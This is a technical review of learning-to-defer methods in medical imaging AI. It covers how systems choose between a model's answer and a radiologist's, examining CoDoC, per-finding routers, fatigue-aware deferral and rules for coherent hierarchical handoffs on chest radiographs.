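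## Choosing which findings to defer

PRAIM's thresholds depended only on the software's suspicion score for each examination, not on whether a radiologist would do better than the software on examinations between the thresholds. In learning to defer, researchers use records of readers' past performance to train a system to choose between the model's answer and a reader's. Almost all the evidence on this approach is retrospective or simulated. Researchers take images that readers have already interpreted, or simulate a reader with chosen error rates, and calculate how accurate the combination would have been.

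### Abstaining when unsure, deferring when the reader is better

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* describes a model that gave confident diagnoses of pneumonia for over half of the test cases and passed the rest to a group of radiologists. The combination was more accurate than either the model or the radiologists alone. Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *RAISE*, recommend a similar guardrail for radiology software in general, which would flag highly uncertain outputs for review. A hospital can add this kind of confidence check without collecting data on its radiologists.

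But a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the reader. Suppose a model and a reader could each assess 100 radiographs for pleural effusion and 100 for infiltration. For each finding, the model has the same confidence on every radiograph, and that confidence equals its accuracy. The model abstains when its confidence is below 80%.

| Finding | Model's confidence | Reader's accuracy | Abstaining below 80% | Deferring to whoever is likelier to be right |
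|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 85% | 95% | Model decides, 15 errors | Reader decides, 5 errors |
| Infiltration | 65% | 60% | Reader decides, 40 errors | Model decides, 35 errors |

Both rules send 100 of the 200 decisions to the reader, but abstention produces 55 errors and deferral produces 40. Abstention doesn't send the effusions to the reader because the model's confidence on them is fairly high, although the reader would be even more accurate.

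Deferral still has risks. It leaves infiltration to a model that is wrong 35% of the time, and a physician who receives the model's answer without its confidence cannot tell how uncertain that answer is. A CT scan or a second reader might be the right course, but neither rule includes those options.

If the reader is equally accurate on every film and every finding, deferring whenever the reader is more likely to be right than the model is the same as abstaining below a fixed confidence threshold. For a reader who is right 90% of the time, that threshold is 90%. Learning about the reader therefore helps only if the reader's accuracy varies in a way that the system can predict.

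### The deferral rule

Let *q* be the model's confidence in its best answer. If the model gives an effusion a 15% probability, its best answer is "absent" and *q* is 0.85. Let *r* be the chance that the reader would be correct on an image like this one, and let *c* be the cost of asking the reader, measured in errors. If the model decides, the expected cost is 1 − *q*. If the reader decides, it is (1 − *r*) + *c*. Deferring is cheaper when

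(1 − *r*) + *c* < 1 − *q*, which is the same as *r* > *q* + *c*.

The reader should therefore decide when the reader's chance of being correct exceeds the model's confidence by more than the penalty for asking. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that comparing *r* with *q* gives the fewest errors possible when there is no penalty, and note that the same analysis can easily include one. A penalty of 0.02 means that a department would accept two more errors in 100 decisions to spare its readers those 100 decisions. In the effusion example, the reader has a ten-point advantage, so deferral is worthwhile at any penalty below 0.10.

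The rule needs a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. An overconfident model would keep cases it should pass on. The router also has to estimate the reader's chance *r*, usually from the image or the model's score. The reader may also have the request form and earlier films, and the router has to predict from the image alone when these will help.

This version of the rule also weights all errors equally. Suppose a model gives a pneumothorax a 10% probability, and the reader is right 88% of the time whether or not there is one. The model's answer, "absent," has a 10% chance of being wrong and the reader's has a 12% chance, so the case stays with the model. Now suppose a missed pneumothorax is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 for answering "absent," 0.90 for answering "present," and 0.10 × 0.12 × 10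 + 0.90 × 0.12 = 0.23 for deferring to the reader, so the reader should decide. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation allows unequal weights, but someone has to choose them.

### Training the router

The router, which many papers call a rejector, chooses whether the model or the reader decides. To train it, researchers need the correct answer and a reader's answer for each image, but few datasets contain both. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) stress in *Who Should Predict?* that the two are different. For a chest radiograph, the correct answer might come from a consensus of three or more radiologists, and the reader's answer from one radiologist who took no part in the consensus.

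Training aims to minimize a neural network's errors, but a small adjustment to the network usually leaves the error count unchanged, so the count doesn't show which direction is better. Researchers therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the error count that changes with every small adjustment. A surrogate is consistent if, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing it leads to the same decisions as minimizing errors.

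Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each finding the network divides a total of 100% among "present," "absent" and "defer." Training rewards it for the share it puts on the correct answer and, if the reader was right about that image, also for the share it puts on "defer." In symbols, the loss for one image is

−log *s*(correct answer) − [reader was right] × log *s*(defer),

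where *s* is the share and the bracket is 1 if the reader was right and 0 if not. Take an effusion that the model considers 85% likely and on which the reader is right 95% of the time. The ideal shares are 0.85/1.95 = 43.6% for "present," 0.15/1.95 = 7.7% for "absent" and 0.95/1.95 = 48.7% for "defer." The largest share is "defer," which is also what the rule gives when asking is free.

Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CheXpert radiographs, with a separate decision about whether to defer for each of five findings. They simulated an expert who was more accurate on films showing support devices, as if the expert knew those patients' histories. Their method did better than separately training a model and a predictor of the expert's accuracy and comparing the two. That comparison did better than a rule that used only the model's confidence, except when the simulated expert was equally accurate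 on all films, where these two simpler methods tied, as expected from the argument above.

The test also exposed a clinical weakness in deferring findings based on the model's confidence alone. Most findings are absent on most films, so the model was very confident whenever it answered "absent," and the confidence-only rule never deferred those answers. A patient whose disease the model missed would never have reached the expert under that rule.

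Training the model and the router together focuses the model on cases that readers find difficult, but this is hard to do well. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false, no fast method can guarantee a pair much better than guessing, even with linear models and when a perfect pair exists. This is a worst-case result, and practical methods often do much better.

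Hospitals usually cannot retrain a product they have bought. The manufacturer may keep the model secret, and regulators may have cleared only one fixed version. A two-stage system leaves the model unchanged and trains only the router. The model then cannot adapt to the readers, but the router can be small, and the hospital can train it on its own cases.

### CoDoC: one score for the whole examination

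CoDoC is the best-known early system of this kind in imaging. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, most of them at Google or DeepMind, presented it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and a version of the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023.

CoDoC's router receives only the diagnostic model's score for the examination. The developers first collect past cases with a known outcome, the model's score and the clinicians' decision. They use these cases to estimate how the clinicians and the model compare at each score, and the router defers to the clinicians at scores where the estimates show they do better. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity. When the past cases include few cancers, many different thresholds fit them equally well, so the developers smooth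 the estimates first. Smoothing helped on the smallest dataset and made almost no difference on the larger ones.

The main test used archived mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. When CoDoC deferred to the usual double reading, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, sensitivity was at least as good, and the number of readings per examination fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Another setting raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%, which increased false positives by about a quarter, from 3.9 to 4.9 per 100 women without cancer. Dvijotham and colleagues count that specificity as non-inferior because they allowed a margin of five percentage points, which is generous for screening.

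On an American dataset with a different manufacturer's model, specificity rose from 84.5% to 90.9% while sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, and radiologists read about half as many examinations. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity estimate is imprecise.

Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial products that read chest radiographs for tuberculosis, using images from screening centers in Dhaka. It improved specificity for three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points but did not improve the two strongest. To test whether a better router could have helped, they trained one on the test cases themselves and allowed it up to ten separate score ranges for deferral. Even with these advantages, it hardly improved on the two products. A router using only those products' scores therefore could not have gained much, though one that also used the image might have.

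All these results assume that clinicians would have made the same decisions if they had received only the deferred cases. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting "hypothetical" in its own announcement. CoDoC also allocates at the case level, because one score leads to one decision about the whole examination.

Later work has extended the idea to other kinds of imaging. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that stages liver fibrosis (scarring) on CT and chooses between a model and a radiologist. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at early fibrosis, and the system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

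### Three choices for each finding

A chest radiograph is checked for many findings, and the person or program best able to assess them may differ from one finding to the next. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, train a router that assigns each finding separately to the model, to a reader working without AI, or to a reader who also sees the model's output. Because AI output helps readers on some findings and misleads them on others, such a router would in principle show it only where it helps.

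Sun and colleagues' main dataset, Collab-CXR, contains 324 chest radiographs that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance in an earlier experiment. Up to ten radiologists contributed readings, but the combination varied from film to film. A separate router for each radiologist would have had very little data, so they pooled the readings into one composite reader. They used the 14 findings for which the dataset also has the model's output, kept the model fixed and repeated each experiment on 20 random splits of the data.

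They repeated the comparison on two larger datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. The table gives the share of individual findings decided correctly, and each router column shows the best version.

| Dataset | Model alone | Reader alone | Guided reader | Router choosing model or reader | Router with all three choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
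| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, the three-way router deferred 38.2% of decisions to readers. It would reduce errors to 25 per 1,000 decisions, compared with 77 when guided readers decide everything. Classic deferral, which has no option of guidance, gained nothing on this dataset.

The best router on Collab-CXR was a small neural network trained with an ordinary loss. A network trained with a formal surrogate loss for deferral reached at most 94.4%, and with image features it did little or no better than the model alone. The surrogate's consistency guarantee assumes unlimited data, and there were only 324 radiographs.

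Sun and colleagues claim too much when they call their study the first to evaluate learning to defer on real medical images with human annotations, because CoDoC had already used real decisions by British and American clinicians. Their newer contributions are the option of guidance and the test, on real readings, of a separate choice for each finding.

### Reasons to doubt the 97.5%

The router did just as well (97.5%) when its only input was the name of the finding. Such a router makes the same choice for a given finding, such as effusion, on every radiograph, so it amounts to 14 fixed rules that do not adapt to the patient. Adding the raw image features made the best network worse (94.4%).

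A list like that could still be useful, and a hospital could check it more easily than a neural network. But the size of the gain is hard to explain. If the 14 findings count equally, rising from the model's 92.0% to 97.5% requires improvements totaling 77 percentage points, such as 11 points on each of seven findings. Choosing between the model and the unaided reader gained nothing, so nearly all of this would have to come from guided readers. Yet guided readers were only 0.3 points better than the model on average, so they would have to be far better on some findings and far worse on others. The paper does not list the router's choice for each finding, so readers of the paper cannot check this.

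Sun and colleagues suspect that the classic router failed because it overfitted a small dataset, learning accidents of the training cases. That is possible, but choosing between two options for each of 14 findings is not much to learn. The paper notes that the model beat unaided readers by its largest margins on effusion, an enlarged heart and fracture. Since the model and the readers had almost the same average, the readers must have been better on other findings, and a router that received the finding's name should have been able to use that difference. The 97.5% result needs repeating on new radiographs before anyone treats it as an estimate of what a hospital would gain.

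Pooling several radiologists' opinions is also a problem because the result doesn't represent any actual reader. Pooling usually cancels some individual mistakes, and it hides how differently radiologists respond to guidance. A rule to always show the AI output for effusions might help ten radiologists on average but worsen the readings of the one on duty.

The two larger datasets do not settle these doubts. They contain real readings without AI but none with it, so Sun and colleagues simulated both the model and the guided reader by flipping correct answers at a rate that depended on the finding. A router that learns these differences between findings has recovered a pattern the researchers built in. By design, the simulated guided reader also fell between the model and the unaided reader in all but 7% to 14% of cases. An option between two others is rarely the best, so it is unclear why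 adding this option raised accuracy on CheXpert from 95.0% to 98.8%.

Accuracy is also a weak measure for rare findings, because a program that always answers "absent" scores highly and misses every case. Sun and colleagues do not report sensitivity, so readers cannot tell whether the router's remaining errors are mostly false alarms or missed disease.

Deferring 38.2% of decisions means deferring about five of the 14 findings on an average radiograph. A router that uses only the finding's name defers the same findings every time, so a reader would still have to open every image, and the reader's share of the work would not necessarily be 38.2%. The router also decides each finding separately, so it could defer lung opacity while the model makes its own assertion about consolidation, which is a subtype of lung opacity.

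### What the rule assumes about the reader

The deferral rule depends on estimating a reader's accuracy from past readings. There is some evidence that this works across readers. When Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on British readers whose decisions had not been used in training, sensitivity or specificity improved for every reader. But deferral changes the mix of cases that readers see, and in an experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the mix affected radiologists' judgments. The rule may therefore rely on accuracy measured under conditions that changed once it was put into use.

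Readers' skill varies by finding. *CentaurMD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 4,375 chest radiographs with 13,080 annotations by 22 radiologists. The radiologists' sensitivity was about 42% for fractures, 62% for nodules or masses, 71% for pneumothorax and 83% for airspace opacity. A router that assumed the same level of skill for all four would often make bad choices about which findings to defer.

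CentaurMD uses these differences by combining the reader's and the model's answers on every finding, rather than deferring any. The weights depend on the finding, the image and the reader's usual mistakes. The combined answers were wrong on 6.1% of labels, compared with 7.1% for readers alone. A rival method that defers findings had slightly more errors (6.8%) but scored much higher on a measure that balances sensitivity and specificity, 0.89 against 0.72. For rare findings, that balance may matter more than total errors. Combining answers also saves no reading time, because the radiologist still has to assess every finding.

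The value of that time enters the deferral rule as the cost *c*, but departments seldom have a number for it. Mozannar and colleagues instead cap the share of cases that the system may defer. If radiologists have time for 40% of the decisions, the department sets the cap at 40%, and the router defers the cases where readers have the greatest advantage over the model. A cap is easier to set than a value for *c*, but it implies one. On a day with many difficult cases, the cap forces the model to decide some that a reader would have handled better.

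A rule that treats the penalty for deferring and the radiologist's accuracy as fixed also leaves out fatigue. Suppose a radiologist reads a certain kind of film correctly 95% of the time in the morning and 80% after a long session, while the model is right 85% of the time. The same film should then go to the radiologist in the morning but to the model after a long session. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that takes this into account. FALCON decides whether to defer based on the image and the number of cases the person has already handled in the session. Each deferral makes the person a little more tired for later cases, so the system may handle an image itself to keep the person fresher for a harder one. It is trained by trial and error on simulated sessions, with upper and lower limits on how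 much it defers.

FALCON was more accurate than four earlier deferral methods on all four datasets and at every level of human involvement. But the people in these tests were simulated, and the images were everyday photographs, pictures labeled by emotion, microscope images of mouse bone and slides of colon tissue, not radiographs. For the colon slides, the simulated expert's accuracy peaks at 90% to 100% and then falls toward 60% to 70% within a session of 100 images. Such a steep decline favors a system designed to account for fatigue, so FALCON's advantage with real radiologists would depend on how fast they tire. FALCON also counts every deferred case as equally tiring, even though a good router sends the reader mostly difficult ones.

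## What makes a handoff coherent

A router that treats each finding separately could give a radiologist the output "lung opacity: please decide; consolidation: present." Consolidation is a kind of lung opacity, so marking it present already implies that lung opacity is present. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Learning to Defer for Medical Imaging* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that identify and exclude such outputs. It supports the rules with definitions, proofs and small worked examples, which establish what they imply but not whether they help readers interpret radiographs.

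### Findings as a tree

Strong and colleagues arrange findings in a tree. Every finding below the top level has exactly one parent, a broader finding that includes it. In their illustration, lung opacity is the parent of edema, infiltration and consolidation. If a child is present, its parent must be too, so an absent parent rules out all its children. *Practical Imaging Interpretation in Patients Suspected of Having Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, for example, defines consolidation as an area of increased lung opacity. An image can show several children of the same parent, such as edema and consolidation.

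The model labels each finding in the tree as absent or present, or defers the decision to the reader. A finding such as consolidation is either present or absent whoever decides, so deferring does not add a third possible result. The model must take one of these three actions for every finding in the tree, so none of them can go unmentioned, though findings outside the tree still can.

The scheme also makes an open-world assumption, under which a parent finding can be present even if none of its listed children is. A model may therefore assert an opacity and exclude edema, infiltration and consolidation, because the cause could be a tumor. Without this assumption, the same output would be a contradiction. The assumption also affects what a model may defer. A model that has asserted an opacity and excluded edema and consolidation can still leave infiltration for the reader to decide. If the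 three subtypes covered every possibility, infiltration would have to be present.

Existing chest radiograph labels mostly fit this assumption. *VinDr-CXR* (2020), which describes a public collection of annotated radiographs, defines lung opacity as a "blanket tag including but not limited to" consolidation, fibrosis, nodules and several other findings. *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models and multi-type annotations* (2024) takes a similar approach when merging labels from written reports. If a radiologist reports only that there is no edema, the merged label for lung opacity is "not mentioned" rather than "absent," because other subtypes could still be present.

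A World Health Organization scheme comes closer to a closed list. According to *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study*, it includes the category "other infiltrate" for linear or patchy densities that do not meet the criteria for alveolar consolidation. If that category covered every opacity other than consolidation, a model output marking an opacity as present and consolidation as absent would also imply "other infiltrate".

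### The three requirements

The requirements are easiest to state in terms of completions. A completion marks every finding as present or absent, obeys the tree and agrees with everything the model has asserted. Deferred findings may go either way. If *a* is the model's set of actions and *y* a full set of answers, the completions are

Comp(*a*) = { *y* that obey the tree, with *y*ᵥ = *a*ᵥ for every finding *v* that the model has not deferred }.

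A coherent handoff must have at least one completion. "Opacity absent, edema present" has none, because edema is a type of opacity. Strong and colleagues call this a taxonomic contradiction, and it can occur even in a system that never defers.

A coherent handoff must also obey the handoff contract, the rule about what a model may still assert once it has deferred a related finding. Under the main contract, Selective-Exclusion, a model that has deferred a parent finding may exclude or defer its children, but may not assert that one is present. "Opacity deferred, consolidation present" is therefore a delegation violation. It has completions, so it is logically possible, but opacity is present in all of them, so the model's output already settles the finding it deferred to the reader.

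The remaining requirement is deductive closure. If all completions agree about a finding, the model must state that answer rather than defer. "Opacity absent, infiltration deferred" is a deductive defect because infiltration cannot be present without an opacity.

The table covers every combination for one parent and one child.

| Lung opacity | Subtype absent | Subtype present | Subtype deferred |
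|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Coherent | Taxonomic contradiction | Deductive defect |
| Present | Coherent | Coherent | Coherent |
| Deferred | Coherent | Delegation violation | Coherent |

In a larger tree, it is enough to check each finding against its immediate parent. One parent with three children has 81 possible outputs, of which 36 are coherent. Of the other 45, 19 are taxonomic contradictions, 19 are delegation violations and 7 are deductive defects.

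Selective-Exclusion, the requirement that rules out the delegation violation, forbids nothing that the other two requirements allow. When the model asserts consolidation, every completion includes an opacity, so deductive closure already requires the model to assert opacity too. The separate name still helps in diagnosing what went wrong, but anyone who objects to this contract is objecting to deductive closure.

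A coherent handoff can also be useless, as when a model defers every finding or declares every finding absent. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) describes a similar problem for classifiers that may choose a broader category when they are unsure. They can always be right by choosing the category at the top of the tree, which contains no information. On a radiograph, a sensible use of broader categories would be to assert an opacity and defer its subtypes, so the reader at least knows where to look.

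### The record after the reader has answered

Suppose the model's output for the breathless patient asserts consolidation but defers opacity to the radiologist. The radiologist decides that the haze at the base of the lung is only a fold of skin and enters "no opacity." The record then shows a consolidation without an opacity. A deductive defect can lead to the same kind of contradiction. If the model excludes opacity but defers infiltration, and the radiologist finds an infiltration, the record shows an infiltration in a lung with no opacity. In both cases the contradiction appears only after the radiologist has ruled on the deferred finding. A physician choosing between diuretics and antibiotics then has to guess which entry is correct.

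Strong and colleagues prove that a coherent handoff cannot produce a record with opacity absent and a subtype present, as long as the reader's own answers follow the tree. If the model excluded opacity, it also excluded every subtype. If it asserted opacity, then opacity is present in the record. If it deferred opacity, it either excluded each subtype or deferred it to the same reader, whose answers follow the tree.

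This guarantees consistency, not accuracy. "No opacity, no infiltration" is a consistent record for a patient who has both.

### Choosing finding by finding

Handoffs can be incoherent even when the model's probabilities are exactly right and the system chooses the best action for each finding. When there is no penalty for deferring, Mozannar and Sontag's deferral rule selects whichever of "absent," "present" and "defer" is most likely to give the correct answer. Strong and colleagues apply this rule separately to a parent finding and a child finding in two examples. The child is consolidation in the first example and infiltration in the second.

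In the first example, the system chooses whichever of "absent," "present" and "defer" is most likely to be right. The chance of an opacity is 0.70, and the reader is right about opacity with probability 0.80, so the system defers. The chance of a consolidation is 0.60, but the reader is right about it with probability only 0.40, so the system asserts "present." Together, these two choices are a delegation violation.

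In the second example, the chance of an opacity is 0.20 and the chance of an infiltration is 0.10. The reader has a 0.10 chance of being right about opacity and a 0.95 chance of being right about infiltration. The best separate choices are "absent" for opacity and "defer" for infiltration, and this combination is a deductive defect.

The expected number of errors per film is the chance of an error on the parent plus the chance of an error on the child. The table compares the separate choices with all six coherent pairs.

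| Opacity, subtype | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate choices (incoherent) | Defer, present: 0.60 | Absent, defer: 0.25 |
| Absent, absent | 1.30 | **0.30** |
| Present, absent | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Present, present | **0.70** | 1.70 |
| Present, defer | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Defer, absent | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Defer, defer | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The best coherent pair is "present, present" in the first example and "absent, absent" in the second. With correct probabilities, separate choices never contradict the taxonomy. If "present" is the best action for a child, the child's probability exceeds one half. The parent is at least as likely to be present, so "absent" cannot be the best action for the parent. A check that looks only for contradictory labels would therefore miss both failures.

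Requiring coherence cannot reduce errors on this measure, because it only removes options. It adds 0.10 errors per film in the first example and 0.05 in the second. The first repair moves the decision about opacity from a reader who is right 80% of the time to a model that is right 70% of the time. The second moves the decision about infiltration from a reader who is right 95% of the time to a model that is right 90%.

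The reader in the second example is odd, because someone who is right about opacity only 10% of the time would be far more useful if the hospital reversed every answer. The proof only requires that such a reader be possible, but a more ordinary reader can give the same result. As long as the reader's accuracy on opacity is below 75%, "absent, absent" remains the best coherent pair. Between 75% and 80%, the best repair is to defer both findings, which also leaves infiltration with the reader, who is good at it. At 78%, for instance, this gives 0.27 expected errors, compared with 0.30 for "absent, absent". Above 80%, the separate choices already defer both findings, so no repair is needed.

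In return, the hospital gets a consistent record. If the reader in the first example is equally accurate whether or not there is an opacity, the reader will answer "no opacity" on 38 of 100 such films, and each of those records will contradict the model's finding of consolidation. Whether avoiding 38 contradictory records is worth 10 additional errors depends on how the hospital handles contradictions.

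### Two contracts

Strong and colleagues also consider a stricter contract, strong subtree handoff, under which a model that defers a parent must also defer everything below it. This rules out "opacity deferred, edema absent," which Selective-Exclusion permits. With one parent and three children, the number of coherent outputs falls from 36 to 29.

The difference matters when a model is poor at judging the broad finding but good at excluding one of its subtypes. Suppose it gives opacity a 60% chance and edema a 3% chance, and the reader is right 90% of the time about each. Under Selective-Exclusion, the system can defer opacity to the reader and exclude edema itself, with 13 expected errors in 100 films. Under strong subtree handoff, it has to defer both, with 20. Selective-Exclusion allows every handoff that strong subtree handoff allows, so with accurate probabilities strong subtree handoff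 can never have fewer expected errors, and any advantage it has must come from the way people work.

Selective-Exclusion suits a department that is short of reading time and has checked the model's exclusions on its own patients. It narrows the radiologist's question to whether there is an opacity, given that it is not edema. If the model wrongly excludes edema, the radiologist may answer that question without reconsidering edema. The strict contract suits a radiologist who writes the whole description of the lungs and wants to form an opinion before seeing any of the model's conclusions. It is also easier to explain, because the radiologist is responsible for a deferred finding and all its subtypes.

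Neither contract covers everything a screen may show next to a deferred finding. Sun and colleagues' router can defer a finding and show the reader AI guidance, which may be an outline on the image or a suggested label with a confidence level. Suppose the system defers opacity and displays "consolidation, 60%" as a suggestion. This breaks no rule if only firm assertions count, but a busy reader might treat it much like an assertion. A department that adopts either contract must decide whether it covers suggestions and scores.

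Strong and colleagues' extension to multiple experts lets a parent finding go to one reader and its child to another. They also mention a stricter same-reader contract for departments that want one person to be responsible for a family of findings. Consistency is another reason to prefer the same-reader contract, because the proof that the record is consistent relies on one reader answering both when a parent and its child are deferred. If a general radiologist decides that there is no opacity and a chest specialist decides that there is a consolidation, the record contradicts itself even though the handoff was coherent and each reader was consistent.

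### Redundant deferral as a second look

A deferral is pointless under deductive closure if the model's own assertions imply the answer, but it could still catch errors in those assertions. Breast screening programs use second readers to catch the first reader's errors in the same way.

Suppose the model excludes opacity on 1,000 films like those in the second example, although 200 of them have one, and 100 of those 200 are infiltrations. Suppose also that the reader is right about infiltration 95% of the time on every kind of film. If the system defers infiltration anyway, the reader finds 95 of the 100 infiltrations and raises 45 false alarms. This produces 140 contradictory records, and in 100 of them the model missed an opacity. A contradiction is therefore more often the model's mistake than the reader's.

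The hospital could use that signal by changing the entry for opacity to "present" whenever the reader finds an infiltration. On the 1,000 films, this rule would leave 190 errors, compared with 250 if nobody resolves the contradictions and 300 with the best coherent handoff. Strong and colleagues already apply such a rule to the radiologists' labels in their datasets, where a positive child label makes all its ancestors positive.

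A similar correction works for the delegation violation. In the first example, the system could make its consolidation finding conditional, recording it only if the reader finds an opacity. If the reader is equally accurate on every kind of film, this leaves 46 errors in 100 films, compared with 60 for the separate choices and 70 for the best coherent pair.

The proportional reduction in loss is larger in another example, which Strong and colleagues use to show why a system has to choose actions jointly. Opacity and consolidation are either both present (90% of the time) or both absent. The reader is never wrong about opacity but is wrong about consolidation 40% of the time, and each deferral adds 0.05 to the loss. The best coherent handoff asserts both findings without consulting the reader, for an expected loss of 0.20. Asking the reader about opacity and using the answer for both findings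 would reduce the loss to 0.05.

These calculations show that the three actions are limited because they cannot express "if there is an opacity, it is a consolidation," but they do not show that conditional statements would work better in a reading room. A radiologist who has just seen "no opacity" may look less carefully for an infiltration, and one who has seen a conditional consolidation may be more inclined to find an opacity. Someone also has to build and check the step that corrects the record. Without it, deductive closure is a sensible default, especially if the software writes directly into the report. If the system reliably resolves disagreements, a redundant deferral is closer to an audit than to a mistake, and the screen should label it as a request for a second look.

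### Whether readers share the tree

Strong and colleagues say that their contract draws on input from a coauthor whose clinical affiliation is in anaesthetics, but they do not report testing it with radiologists. A radiologist might accept the logic and still find the output strange, for example when it excludes edema although the model could not judge opacity, the finding above edema in the tree. A more basic problem is that readers may not use the names of findings with the meanings they have in the tree.

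*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a radiologist who adjudicated disagreements between readers attributed many of them to the lack of clinical history, which radiologists routinely use to distinguish between the possible causes of an opacity. Without it, one reader may record the broad term "lung opacity" while another commits to consolidation or edema. If readers treat the broad and specific terms as alternatives, one who ticks "consolidation" but not "lung opacity" does not necessarily think there is no opacity.

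The meanings of the specific terms also vary. *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2020) warns that individuals use one common label differently, and that it may cover any or all of consolidation, fibrosis, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and edema. A label used that way overlaps with others that are meant to be separate categories at the same level. The same paper groups consolidation, pneumonia and fibrosis under focal or multifocal lung opacity, partly because they are often hard to tell apart on a chest radiograph. Infiltration, the vaguest of the three subtypes in the example, seems the most likely to cause such problems.

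Strong and colleagues encountered this problem in their own data. Their opacity tree is only an illustration. For VinDr-CXR, they changed the original hierarchy to fit the annotations, making lung opacity a sibling of consolidation, infiltration and edema under an added parent for all opacity-related findings. In the new tree, "lung opacity absent, consolidation present" is coherent, although it is the standard example of a contradiction in the illustration and conflicts with VinDr-CXR's own definition of lung opacity as a blanket tag. A radiologist who sees "lung opacity: absent" therefore needs to know which tree the software uses.

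They also report that the radiologists' raw labels very rarely conflicted with the tree, though this is less reassuring for VinDr-CXR because they had adapted the tree to that dataset's annotations. They leave frequent conflicts between readers' labels and the tree to future work in hospitals.

Limiting the tree to what the image can show can reduce such disagreement. *PadChest* (2019), which describes another large radiograph collection, puts findings that a radiologist can assert from the image alone in one tree, differential diagnoses in a second and anatomical locations in a third. A radiologist with 20 years of experience reviewed all three. This separation keeps questions that require the patient's history out of the findings tree, though it would not make readers agree about consolidation.

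### Findings with two parents

Some findings do not fit in a tree because they belong under two broader findings. Hydropneumothorax is air and fluid in the space around the lung, so it implies both a pneumothorax and a pleural effusion. *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning* (2021) lists all three as findings.

Strong and colleagues extend Selective-Exclusion to this case by applying the limits from every parent at once. If the model has excluded either parent, it must exclude hydropneumothorax. If it has excluded neither but deferred at least one, it may exclude or defer hydropneumothorax. It may assert hydropneumothorax only if it has asserted both parents. A model that is sure of the air but has left the fluid to the reader therefore cannot claim that both are present, which seems right. The meaning of coherence hardly changes, but the best coherent handoff becomes harder to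 compute.

The extension still needs to record which side each finding is on. If the model asserts a pneumothorax and an effusion, the rules let it exclude hydropneumothorax. That is correct if the air is on the left and the fluid on the right, but wrong if both are on the same side.

The stricter contracts are harder to extend to findings with two parents, such as hydropneumothorax. Suppose the model excludes pneumothorax and defers effusion, which is an ordinary combination. It must then exclude hydropneumothorax because pneumothorax is absent, but strong subtree handoff requires it to defer hydropneumothorax along with effusion, so no action is permitted. Under the same-reader contract, if pneumothorax goes to one reader and effusion to another, the model cannot defer hydropneumothorax to either reader without breaking the contract for the other parent. It can only exclude hydropneumothorax,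 even if the readers then find both pneumothorax and effusion. Both contracts would need an exception for findings with two parents. For strong subtree handoff, the obvious one is to exclude the finding whenever either parent is absent. For the same-reader contract, the system could send both parents to one reader.

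## Methods that produce coherent handoffs, and their test results

Strong and colleagues propose two ways to make a system's outputs coherent. Exact projection leaves a trained network unchanged and corrects its choices on each film. The other method builds the rules into the network and then trains it further. The tests all used stored images and labels. They measured how often each method gives a coherent output and how accurate the combined answers are, but not how radiologists respond.

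### Exact projection

For each finding, the network divides 100% among "absent," "present" and "defer," as in Mozannar and Sontag's method. Suppose it gives these shares for the breathless patient's film.

| Finding | Absent | Present | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 10% | 42% | 48% |
| Consolidation | 15% | 48% | 37% |
| Edema | 57% | 3% | 40% |

Taking the largest share in each row defers opacity, asserts consolidation and excludes edema. This is a delegation violation, which the system could repair by asserting opacity or by deferring consolidation. Projection decides by finding the coherent output whose shares have the largest product. (The software adds logarithms, which gives the same ranking.)

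The method starts at the bottom of the tree. For each action the system could take on opacity, the method finds the best permitted action on each subtype and multiplies the shares.

| Action on opacity | Best permitted action on consolidation | Best permitted action on edema | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent (10%) | Absent (15%) | Absent (57%) | 0.009 |
| Present (42%) | Present (48%) | Absent (57%) | **0.115** |
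| Defer (48%) | Defer (37%) | Absent (57%) | 0.101 |

The system then reads the answer from the top down. The largest product is in the second row, so the system asserts opacity and consolidation and excludes edema. The original choices had a larger product, 0.131, but they violate the contract.

In a deeper tree, each finding passes three totals up to its parent, one for each possible action at the parent. Each total covers the finding and everything below it, so there is no need to compare whole outputs one by one. The VinDr-CXR tree has up to 35 findings after rare ones are removed, which allows about 50 quadrillion combinations of actions, but a single pass needs only a few comparisons per finding.

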